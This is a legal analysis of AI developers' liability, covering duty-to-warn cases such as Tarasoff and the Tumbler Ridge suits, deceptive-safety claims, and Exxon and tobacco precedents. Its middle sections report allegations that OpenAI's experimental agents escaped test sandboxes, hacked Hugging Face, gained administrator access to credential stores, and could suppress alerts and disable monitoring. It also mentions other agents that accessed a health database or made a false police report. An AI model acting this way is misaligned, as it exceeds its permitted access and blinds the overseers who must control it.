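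Other warnings concern a particular user. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, describes a claim by its clients, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also cited risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT. The flags may prove that OpenAI had the information, but his parents still have to show that acting on it would have saved him.

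One set of cases involves a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. *Lyons* concerns his suicide, and a state suit concerns her death. Adams had no account through which OpenAI could have warned her, so the company would have had to work out that she was in danger and contact her or the police.

### When a threat to a stranger requires a warning

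The leading case on warning strangers, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), was also about a forecast. Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist could readily identify her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they soon released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

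People usually have no duty to warn a stranger, but the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because they have a special relationship with their patients. If a therapist determines, or under professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Psychiatrists had argued that they can't reliably predict violence. The court accepted that prediction is difficult and said it didn't expect perfection. But according to the complaint, these therapists had predicted that Poddar would kill, so the general unreliability of such predictions did not excuse them. The court also thought that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. A court might likewise reject a developer's argument that its forecasts are unreliable if the developer had trusted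 one enough to act on it internally.

The duty is narrow, as *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) shows. The county had custody of a juvenile offender who said he would kill a young child in the neighborhood if released, but didn't say which child. The county released him to his mother without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or his mother, because he had threatened no identifiable victim.

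The court doubted that a general warning would have helped. Parents already tell their children to beware of strangers, and if officials issued a warning with every release, people would stop listening. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He thought the county still had a duty to take reasonable precautions even without a named victim. That seems right on these facts, since the mother was one identifiable person who could have watched her son more closely.

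California's legislature later narrowed *Tarasoff* too. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

Lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, may settle whether AI companies have a duty to warn. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members and then six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police about her months earlier but did not (Associated Press, 2026).

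In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described by Michigan Public (2026). The plaintiffs allege that company investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the recommendation (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

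Survivors and families have brought 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in September, which also alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected the recommendation (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

OpenAI has moved to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a readily identifiable person. The motion became public on December 7 (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI also says that ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of the shooter's requests and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help. It similarly argues that it had no duty to warn of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and could not have known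 what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

OpenAI has some good arguments. A therapist examines a patient in person and is trained to assess danger, while a chatbot company sees text from hundreds of millions of people, many of whom are writing fiction or venting. If one in 1,000 of the users its system flags would go on to commit violence, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who were no threat for every one who was. Edelson mentions the concern that such visits could distress young people.

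But the plaintiffs allege that trained staff had read these conversations and judged this threat credible. They don't claim that OpenAI should have reported every flag. If the allegation is true, the case resembles *Tarasoff*, in which a prediction already existed and somebody decided not to pass it on. It is less clear whether there was an identifiable victim. "Real people" may not be specific enough under *Thompson*, although the police could have visited the user without a victim's name.

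California law may not apply. In September, OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, arguing that they raise questions of that province's law and policy (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Neither *Tarasoff* nor *Thompson* binds the courts there.

A ruling against OpenAI would not settle what a developer must do with a forecast about its technology. The investigators were assessing one person, whom the police could have found and questioned, whereas a forecast that a future model will help someone commit a massacre does not identify that person.

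### Dangers that a company creates

A stranger's best argument against a developer may be that the developer created the danger, because that argument doesn't require a special relationship between them. Under Section 39 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on physical and emotional harm, someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, of a type characteristic of that conduct, must use reasonable care to prevent or minimize the harm, even if they did nothing wrong at the time. For example, a driver who blamelessly knocks a pole across the road must use reasonable care to keep it from injuring others.

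A developer might release a model with good reason to think it safe and later learn that the model could break into hospital networks. Section 39 would then require the developer to act, perhaps by restricting the model or alerting the makers of the vulnerable software.

The developer might answer that a criminal, not the company, attacked the hospital. A similar defense failed in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the risk and the teenagers' recklessness was foreseeable. An internal forecast of misuse would make it hard for a developer to call the misuse unforeseeable.

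Courts have been more protective of online services. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he met through a website. The Ninth Circuit held that the site's operator owed him no duty because the site's recommendations and notifications were neutral tools that did not create the danger. An AI developer can make the same argument about a general-purpose model, but it would be less convincing if the model itself had found the security flaw and written the attack.

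A court can also reject a duty because there are too many potential victims. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman alleged that her husband's employer had ignored health rules, so that he caught COVID-19 at work and infected her. The California Supreme Court agreed that such an infection was foreseeable but held that employers have no duty to prevent it. The court reasoned that the duty would expose employers to an enormous number of claims and might lead essential businesses to shut down. A developer facing claims from everyone its model could harm would rely heavily on this ruling.

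### Can a company warn everyone?

*Thompson* suggests that a warning is useful only if it reaches people who can do something about the danger. Warnings based on some forecasts of catastrophe meet this condition better than others.

If a developer expects its next model to find flaws in widely used software, it can warn the companies that maintain the software, and they can fix it. Hospitals, if warned, can keep offline backups. No individual hospital is an identifiable victim, but hospitals as a group are easy to find and can act. A forecast about engineered pathogens would be less useful to the public, though health agencies could stockpile equipment. If the forecast is that a model may escape human control, an ordinary person can do almost nothing except press the government to intervene, and tort law doesn't normally treat a lost chance to lobby as an injury.

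A detailed warning can also help attackers. If a developer announces that its model can defeat a certain kind of network protection, criminals learn what to try. Privately telling the people who can fix that protection carries less risk. So when reasonable care requires a warning, a private one may be enough.

Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose Lab A could have warned every US hospital, and the warning would have led 20% of them to fix a flaw in time. The warning would have prevented about a fifth of the successful attacks. But each hospital that sues must prove that the warning would more likely than not have prevented its own loss, and a 20% chance is well short of that. All of them could lose, even though Lab A's silence clearly did harm. A hospital could improve its chances by showing that it had acted promptly on similar warnings before.

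It would also have to connect the attack to Lab A's model. Attackers may combine several models, and Lab A could argue that the attackers would have succeeded with a rival's model.

These difficulties support the view that a developer's duty is to reduce the danger, and that warning people is only one way to do that. The cases fit this view fairly well. *Tarasoff* required therapists to protect the victim, whether by warning her or by other means, and Section 39 requires reasonable care to minimize harm. On this view, the forecast matters as evidence of how much care was reasonable.

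Judges sometimes explain reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, an approach Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose Lab A forecasts a 40% chance that its next model will gain the ability before the safeguards are ready. If releasing the model would then carry a 10% chance of an attack that does $2 billion of damage, the expected harm is 0.4 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $80 million. A $50 million delay that removes the risk would be worthwhile. If the forecast were 5%, the expected harm would be only $10 million, less than the cost of the delay.

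However, Lab A can test the finished model before deciding whether to release it, so it need not rely on the forecast alone. If the tests find the ability and the safeguards aren't ready, the expected harm is $200 million, and the original 40% no longer matters. The forecast matters more for earlier decisions, such as when to start building safeguards and how securely to isolate the model during training. Juries don't apply this arithmetic literally, and most of the numbers would be guesses.

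A developer can't necessarily defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. They also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if their security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should be similarly responsible for misuse. But special legislation governs nuclear liability in the United States, so the comparison supports a new statute better than it supports a claim under existing law. Several US senators want to create such liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

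A duty to reduce risk also leaves outsiders dependent on the developer's judgment. If a company privately estimates a 40% chance of failure but takes precautions suited to 5%, nobody else can tell until someone is hurt and a court orders the company to hand over its documents. A lawsuit afterward would be a poor substitute for knowing in advance if the catastrophe caused more damage than any company could pay for.

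### Lab A, its customer and a hospital

One of Lab A's customers is a shipping company that uses the current model to write software.

Lab A probably has no duty to warn the customer about the next model while it is still in development, because Lab A hasn't supplied that model and the current one doesn't pose the foreseen danger. If the customer renewed its contract because of the promise on Lab A's website, its complaint would be about a misleading statement.

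Lab A's legal position changes when it releases the new model. Suppose the shipping company gives the model access to internal systems, and the model breaks into a restricted database to finish a task, destroying records. If tests had shown that the model might do this, Lab A should have told its customers, who could have limited the model's access. California excuses makers from warning expert users about risks in their field that they should already know, and Lab A might invoke this rule because the shipping company has its own engineers. But those engineers could not have known about unpublished tests. The company faces a larger obstacle in suing Lab A, because tort law generally leaves purely financial losses between businesses to their contract, which may cap what Lab A has to pay.

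The hospital has never used any of Lab A's models. Criminals use the new model to shut down the hospital's network, and a patient dies because doctors can't see her records. A claim that Lab A should have warned the hospital about the 40% forecast would probably fail. The hospital was one of thousands of possible targets, it already knew that hackers attack hospitals, and it would struggle to prove what it would have done differently if warned.

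It would have a better claim if Lab A's tests had found a flaw in a particular patient-records system. Lab A would then have known whom to contact and what they needed to repair, and its silence would look much more like the therapists' in *Tarasoff*.

The patient's family could instead claim that Lab A was careless to release the model before its safeguards were ready. The forecast would help them show that Lab A had foreseen this kind of attack, and they would not have to prove what the hospital would have done with a warning. The hospital might recover less. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence when the leak had not injured anyone in the businesses or damaged their property. The hospital would have to argue that locked or corrupted data counts as damaged property.

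Lab A would be most exposed to liability if its model attacked the hospital during testing without a criminal directing it, much as OpenAI's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The lab could not then blame an outsider for misusing the model. Its 40% forecast would also be evidence that it had reason to isolate the model more securely before testing.

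## Can developers be sued for misleading the public about safety?

A government lawyer can sue an AI developer for misleading the public about safety without showing that anyone bought its shares, suffered an injury or was deceived on purpose, but private plaintiffs have to show more. Both kinds of suit reached the San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026. California accused OpenAI of falsely reassuring the public, and four nonprofits asked a judge to stop five companies from developing new models. The nonprofits relied heavily on the companies' own warnings.

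### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that safety claims are likely to affect those decisions.

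The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any consumer relied on the claim. Unlike in a securities case, the company can't defend itself by showing that the executives who spoke to the public had never seen the forecast.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2024, the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A developer that says its safeguards will contain its next model needs evidence too, and it may not have enough if its own staff predict that the safeguards will fail.

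The FTC is more lenient about silence. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had known for years that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel at people who opened the fuel cap. The FTC held that saying nothing was not deceptive, because consumers can be wrong about countless things and a company can't correct them all. But it found the silence unfair, since the injuries were serious and farmers could not reasonably have avoided a danger they didn't know about. That reasoning could apply to a developer that knows its current model endangers users, but it fits a forecast about an unreleased model less well.

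Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but states have their own consumer laws. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is especially broad and prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove that a practice is "fraudulent", a plaintiff needs to show only that it is likely to deceive the public. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks almost any other law. Courts disagree about how to define "unfair", but some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness.

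California's attorney general can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law without showing that anyone lost anything. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that the practice cost them money or property and, in a deception case, that they relied on the false claim. In *Kwikset* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money even if the locks worked. A customer who paid for an AI subscription because of the developer's false safety claims could make the same argument.

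Customers have begun to sue AI companies over their marketing. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed over how much use Anthropic's top subscriptions allowed. The judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading", but the case isn't about safety.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, and four of the suit's ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI,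 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. California's new case is unusual because it mainly concerns models that no consumer could use.

### What California says OpenAI knew

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and spent about two and a half days hacking the platform. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Its introduction paraphrases several of OpenAI's public assurances and contrasts them with what the company allegedly knew or did.

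One of OpenAI's assurances was that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If OpenAI missed the signs, it didn't know its oversight was failing. Not knowing would help it against a claim of intentional fraud, but not much under the UCL, because the assurance would have misled the public either way. Bonta has since written that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", which implies that the company saw them (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

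The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI also assured the public that its sandboxes (isolated test environments) were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing real damage. The state alleges that OpenAI pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models it was building. An internal forecast could do more to prove this allegation than the others, because a staff estimate of the chance of an escape, dated before the assurance, would show what the company believed when it spoke.

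OpenAI also gave a broader assurance that it used appropriate safeguards throughout development. Bonta alleges that it "deliberately omits or removes" protections from models during training and experiments, although it includes them in the models it releases. This can be reasonable, since testers often need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. But a member of the public who heard the assurance probably wouldn't guess that OpenAI was removing safeguards.

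The state also disputes OpenAI's claim that it monitors its models robustly. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Because OpenAI disclosed this itself, months after the attack, the disclosure is better evidence that its earlier assurances were wrong than that it was hiding the problem.

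OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator privileges on important company systems, including the store for its passwords and keys, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. If OpenAI already knew about many of these incidents when it praised its oversight, the praise was misleading and the company had reason to know it. If it found them in a review after July, they show that its monitoring was poor but are weaker evidence that it was dishonest.

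Nearly all of these allegations concern past or present facts rather than predictions. The closest the introduction comes to a forecast is a warning about loss of control. It attributes the warning to current and former OpenAI employees, and the wording matches Paul Christiano's public statement in September.

California's AI safety statute, SB 53, separately prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Bonta does not appear to have sued under it. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Boone and Smalley, 2026) also describes only those two claims. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly by arguing that violating it is an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. An attack on one company's servers may fall well short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which could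 explain why Bonta preferred the older laws.

### Nuisance, subpoenas and money

In California, a public nuisance is something that affects a considerable number of people at once, for example by harming their health or interfering with their use of property. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet and forces governments and businesses to pay to protect themselves. He wants the court to prevent future attacks, so it may have to consider how likely they are. OpenAI's own estimates of that likelihood would be relevant even if it told the public nothing false.

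OpenAI could reply that the July attack is over and that it has strengthened its safeguards. It could also argue that nuisance law traditionally dealt with hazards such as smoke and blocked roads, and should not be extended to software research. California courts have extended it before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Failing to warn would not have been enough to make them liable, which may be one reason Bonta paired his nuisance claim with the allegations about public assurances.

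California tried to get OpenAI's records before suing. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In the complaint, Bonta alleges that the company handed over "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses it of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

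A company with no duty to publish a forecast may still have to give it to investigators. California's attorney general can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. OpenAI could object that some records are privileged or too sensitive to share, but a forecast isn't privileged just because it would embarrass the company.

Bonta wants an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, repayment of money that people lost, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each defendant to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. How the court counts violations could matter more than that maximum. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But in deception cases, courts often count misleading communications instead. In 2022,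 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Smalley reports that the company pointed to its technical report on the attack, an independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. This response is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI did nothing after July, but it doesn't address whether the company's earlier assurances were true. Their truth doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's rivals share the weakness.

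### When the warnings become the evidence

Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their case, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, also relies on the UCL. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

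These plaintiffs argue that the companies have accurately described an intolerable danger, so they don't need to prove that the companies lied. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP is the lead law firm). They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's fear of "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of insurance, which the company repeated in an amended filing two days before the plaintiffs sued.

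Some of these quotations are weak evidence. Altman's remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and he followed it with a line about the great companies AI would create in the meantime. "Really, really badly" is also vaguer than a forecast that everyone will die. The plaintiffs have better evidence in recent incidents, such as an agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and another that gave the Philadelphia police a false report. They also allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, which, if true, is a present fact that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

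According to Swenson, the plaintiffs say the companies' conduct is unlawful because it puts public health at risk and disrupts people's use of their property, including computers. This allegation closely resembles the definition of a nuisance. The companies' warnings are evidence that they understood the danger and went ahead.

California bases its deception claim on reassuring statements about safety, whereas the nonprofits treat candid statements about risk as admissions. A company could avoid a claim like California's by describing its doubts honestly, but this would give plaintiffs evidence for a claim like the nonprofits'. Saying nothing would reduce both risks, at least until someone obtained the company's internal documents.

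The two suits overlap, however, because Bonta also uses OpenAI's warnings against it, arguing that a company that had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade should have foreseen one. A warning is not unlawful in itself, so the nonprofits must still prove that developing these models is unlawful or unfair. A chief executive's guess about the future of humanity may do little to prove that.

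### How the companies might defend themselves

No ruling in either case had been reported by early December 2026. The companies' likely defenses differ considerably between the two.

OpenAI could argue that some of its assurances were opinions or puffery, as companies do in securities cases. In a 2003 case about the satellite television company EchoStar, a California appeals court held that "crystal clear" video was too vague to support a suit, but that a promise of 50 channels was specific enough. By that standard, "appropriate safeguards" might be puffery, while a claim of constant oversight could be false if nobody was monitoring. An opinion can still be deceptive under the FTC's policy if the company doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis. Much will depend on the exact words and date of each assurance.

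OpenAI could also argue that it had disclosed the same risks by publicly discussing dangerous cyber capabilities and misbehaving models, so a careful reader would not have thought its testing was free of risk. But a general warning that AI agents can misbehave doesn't disclose that a particular sandbox is weak. Courts have also been unwilling to make consumers search for corrections. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the Ninth Circuit let a suit proceed over pictures of fruit on a children's snack, although the ingredient list showed that the snack contained none of those fruits.

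Free speech is a more serious defense, because the First Amendment strongly protects contributions to public debate but does not protect misleading commercial speech. The closest California precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions at its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court held that these could be commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.

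On that reasoning, a developer's statement about how it tests models could be commercial speech even if it appears in a research post. Its chief executive's views on whether AI will destroy civilization look much more like public debate. That distinction helps the companies less against the nonprofits, who are challenging the companies' conduct and using the companies' statements as evidence, which the First Amendment generally allows. The companies might still argue that an order against releasing models would restrict speech.

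Lack of standing could defeat the nonprofits' claims but not the state's. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the dangers of AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that this was enough for standing if the work served the group's existing mission and wasn't preparation for the lawsuit. A consumer group that postponed other projects may meet that test. The Alliance for Secure AI could find this harder if it would have campaigned about dangerous AI anyway.

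Even if the nonprofits have standing, a court might not order five companies to halt AI development. UCL injunctions are discretionary, and California courts sometimes refuse UCL claims that would require them to set complex economic policy, as this order probably would. A judge who accepted much of the nonprofits' evidence might still order something narrower, such as better isolation during tests, which is closer to what Bonta wants.

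### Lab A's website again

California could sue Lab A over the promise on its website. Given the 40% forecast, "will be in place" is likely to mislead a reasonable customer. It wouldn't matter if the executive who approved the page had never seen the forecast. Lab A's best argument might be that customers didn't care, because they were buying the current model and the forecast was about the next one. A court might accept that argument for a customer who wanted a month of coding help, but not for a customer building its business around Lab A's future models.

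The shipping company that uses Lab A's model would have a harder time suing than the state would. It would have to show that it relied on the promise and lost money, and California courts have limited UCL suits by sophisticated businesses over their own contracts. The hospital never saw the website, so it could not claim that Lab A deceived it.

If Lab A had instead written that its safeguards had a substantial chance of being late, a deception claim would probably fail. A nonprofit could quote the admission in a suit to stop Lab A from training the model, but it would also need evidence that Lab A was likely to do something dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Lab A could keep the model isolated until then, so the chance of an attack could be lower than the 40% chance that the safeguards are late.

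## What happened in other industries when private forecasts contradicted public statements?

Courts and regulators have penalized companies for contradicting their own internal research, but mostly over findings about products already in use. Forecasts have been harder to use as grounds for a penalty. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately while its executives cast doubt on such predictions, yet by December 2026 no trial had ended in a judgment against the company for casting that doubt. Two federal statutes require makers of chemicals and consumer products to report certain dangers even if they have said nothing in public, so regulators don't need to prove a contradiction.

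### Exxon's warming projections

In 1977, a scientist at Exxon, the oil company that became ExxonMobil in 1999, briefed its top managers on the greenhouse effect. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how well the company's scientists predicted warming over the next quarter-century. Of the 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications they searched, 12 contained projections they could test. Those 12 sources included 16 temperature projections, 12 of which came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academics.

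The researchers compared the projected warming per decade with the measured warming. Forecasters can understand the climate and still guess wrong about future emissions, so the researchers also compared projected and measured warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trapped. They counted a projection as accurate if it matched the measurements within the margin of error.

By the first measure, 10 of the 16 projections were accurate, or 63%. By the second, 12 were, or 75%. Some graphs contained several projections, and counting each graph or table once raised the first result to 10 of 12, or 83%. On average, Exxon's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections. Greater stated uncertainty makes this kind of test easier to pass, but Exxon's was only slightly larger than that of independent academics.

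Exxon's executives spoke differently in public. In 1999, chief executive Lee Raymond said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

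This contrast is damaging, but it doesn't prove fraud. Five of the 12 documents were scientific papers that anyone could read. The other seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, the last written 30 years before Tillerson spoke. A court would also ask what the speaker believed at the time, and a forecast that later proves accurate may not have seemed reliable when the scientists made it. The 1982 projection is stronger evidence than most because Exxon circulated it widely among its managers. A 1988 memo that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science is also stronger evidence.

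Massachusetts's attorney general sued Exxon in October 2019, alleging that the company had known for decades that fossil fuels were changing the climate and had misled consumers and investors about it. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the state's highest court refused in 2022 to dismiss the suit under a law that protects people who petition the government. In April 2026 the parties were still arguing over a protective order, and the database lists no trial. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in some climate suits against oil companies.

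### Two prices for carbon

New York took Exxon to trial first, but its case was narrower. It concerned the company's assumptions about what future climate rules would cost, not its forecasts of global warming.

Exxon publicly described a "proxy cost" of carbon, rising to as much as $80 a ton by 2040 in some countries, which it used to predict how climate policies would affect the world's demand for energy. Inside the company, planners estimated how much each proposed project's greenhouse gas emissions would cost. New York alleged that the planners often used lower figures, such as $40 a ton. It accused Exxon of lying about its use of the proxy cost so that shareholders would think the company more prudent than it was, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York's Climate-Change Accounting Case* (2019).

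For a project that emits a million tons a year, the gap between $80 and $40 a ton is $40 million a year. New York saw that as a hidden cost. Exxon replied that it used one figure to estimate what a project's own government would charge it and the other to estimate global demand, which depends on policies everywhere.

Under New York's Martin Act, the state didn't need to prove that Exxon meant to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on what the company said. It still had to prove that Exxon had made a misleading statement that mattered to investors. In December 2019, after 12 days of trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had failed to do so.

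Ostrager accepted that the two costs were different measures and found that Exxon's disclosures had not misled investors about them. He also doubted that a reasonable investor would base decisions on assumptions about costs 20 or 30 years away, for projects nobody had yet identified. He noted that the state had promised to call investors who felt misled but produced none, and that it had no evidence that Exxon's 2014 reports on climate risk had moved the market. New York did not appeal. Anderson (2020), a letter from one of Exxon's lawyers to another court in *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey*, includes a copy of the ruling.

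Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", so his ruling doesn't decide whether Exxon misled the public about warming. But it shows how a plaintiff can lose by comparing two numbers that look alike but measure different things.

A pension fund's suit in Texas ended in a similar way. In 2023, Judge Ed Kinkeade found that Exxon's alleged misstatements about climate costs had not affected its share price, and refused to let investors sue over them as a class. The class claims that reached trial were about Canadian oil sands and gas assets in the Rocky Mountains, so the verdict is little evidence of how a jury would treat climate forecasts. The jury rejected those claims in May 2026 after less than four hours, according to *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026), an announcement by Exxon's lawyers, Paul,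 Weiss.

### How tobacco research became proof of fraud

Tobacco companies researched harm that cigarettes were already doing. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Five years later, three British industry scientists toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive.

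The companies told the public the opposite. In a January 1954 newspaper advertisement, they wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." In 1994, seven chief executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Both statements were phrased as opinions, like those the Supreme Court later considered in *Omnicare*, so what the companies really believed was central to the case.

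The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a statute Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime. The government had to show that the companies had worked together to commit a series of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. Those crimes require specific intent to defraud, which is harder to prove than the recklessness that is usually enough in a securities suit.

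Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in 2006 after a nine-month trial. She found that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deny the health effects of smoking, according to Judge Sentelle's summary in a later appeal.

The companies objected that a corporation doesn't commit fraud just because a scientist in one department knows something that a spokesman in another denies. On appeal, in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit doubted that a court could find an intent to defraud by adding together what different employees knew. But it upheld Kessler's findings because there was enough evidence that the executives responsible for the denials knew they were false. Part of the suit over Cruise's driverless cars failed because investors could not make this connection between the data and the people who spoke.

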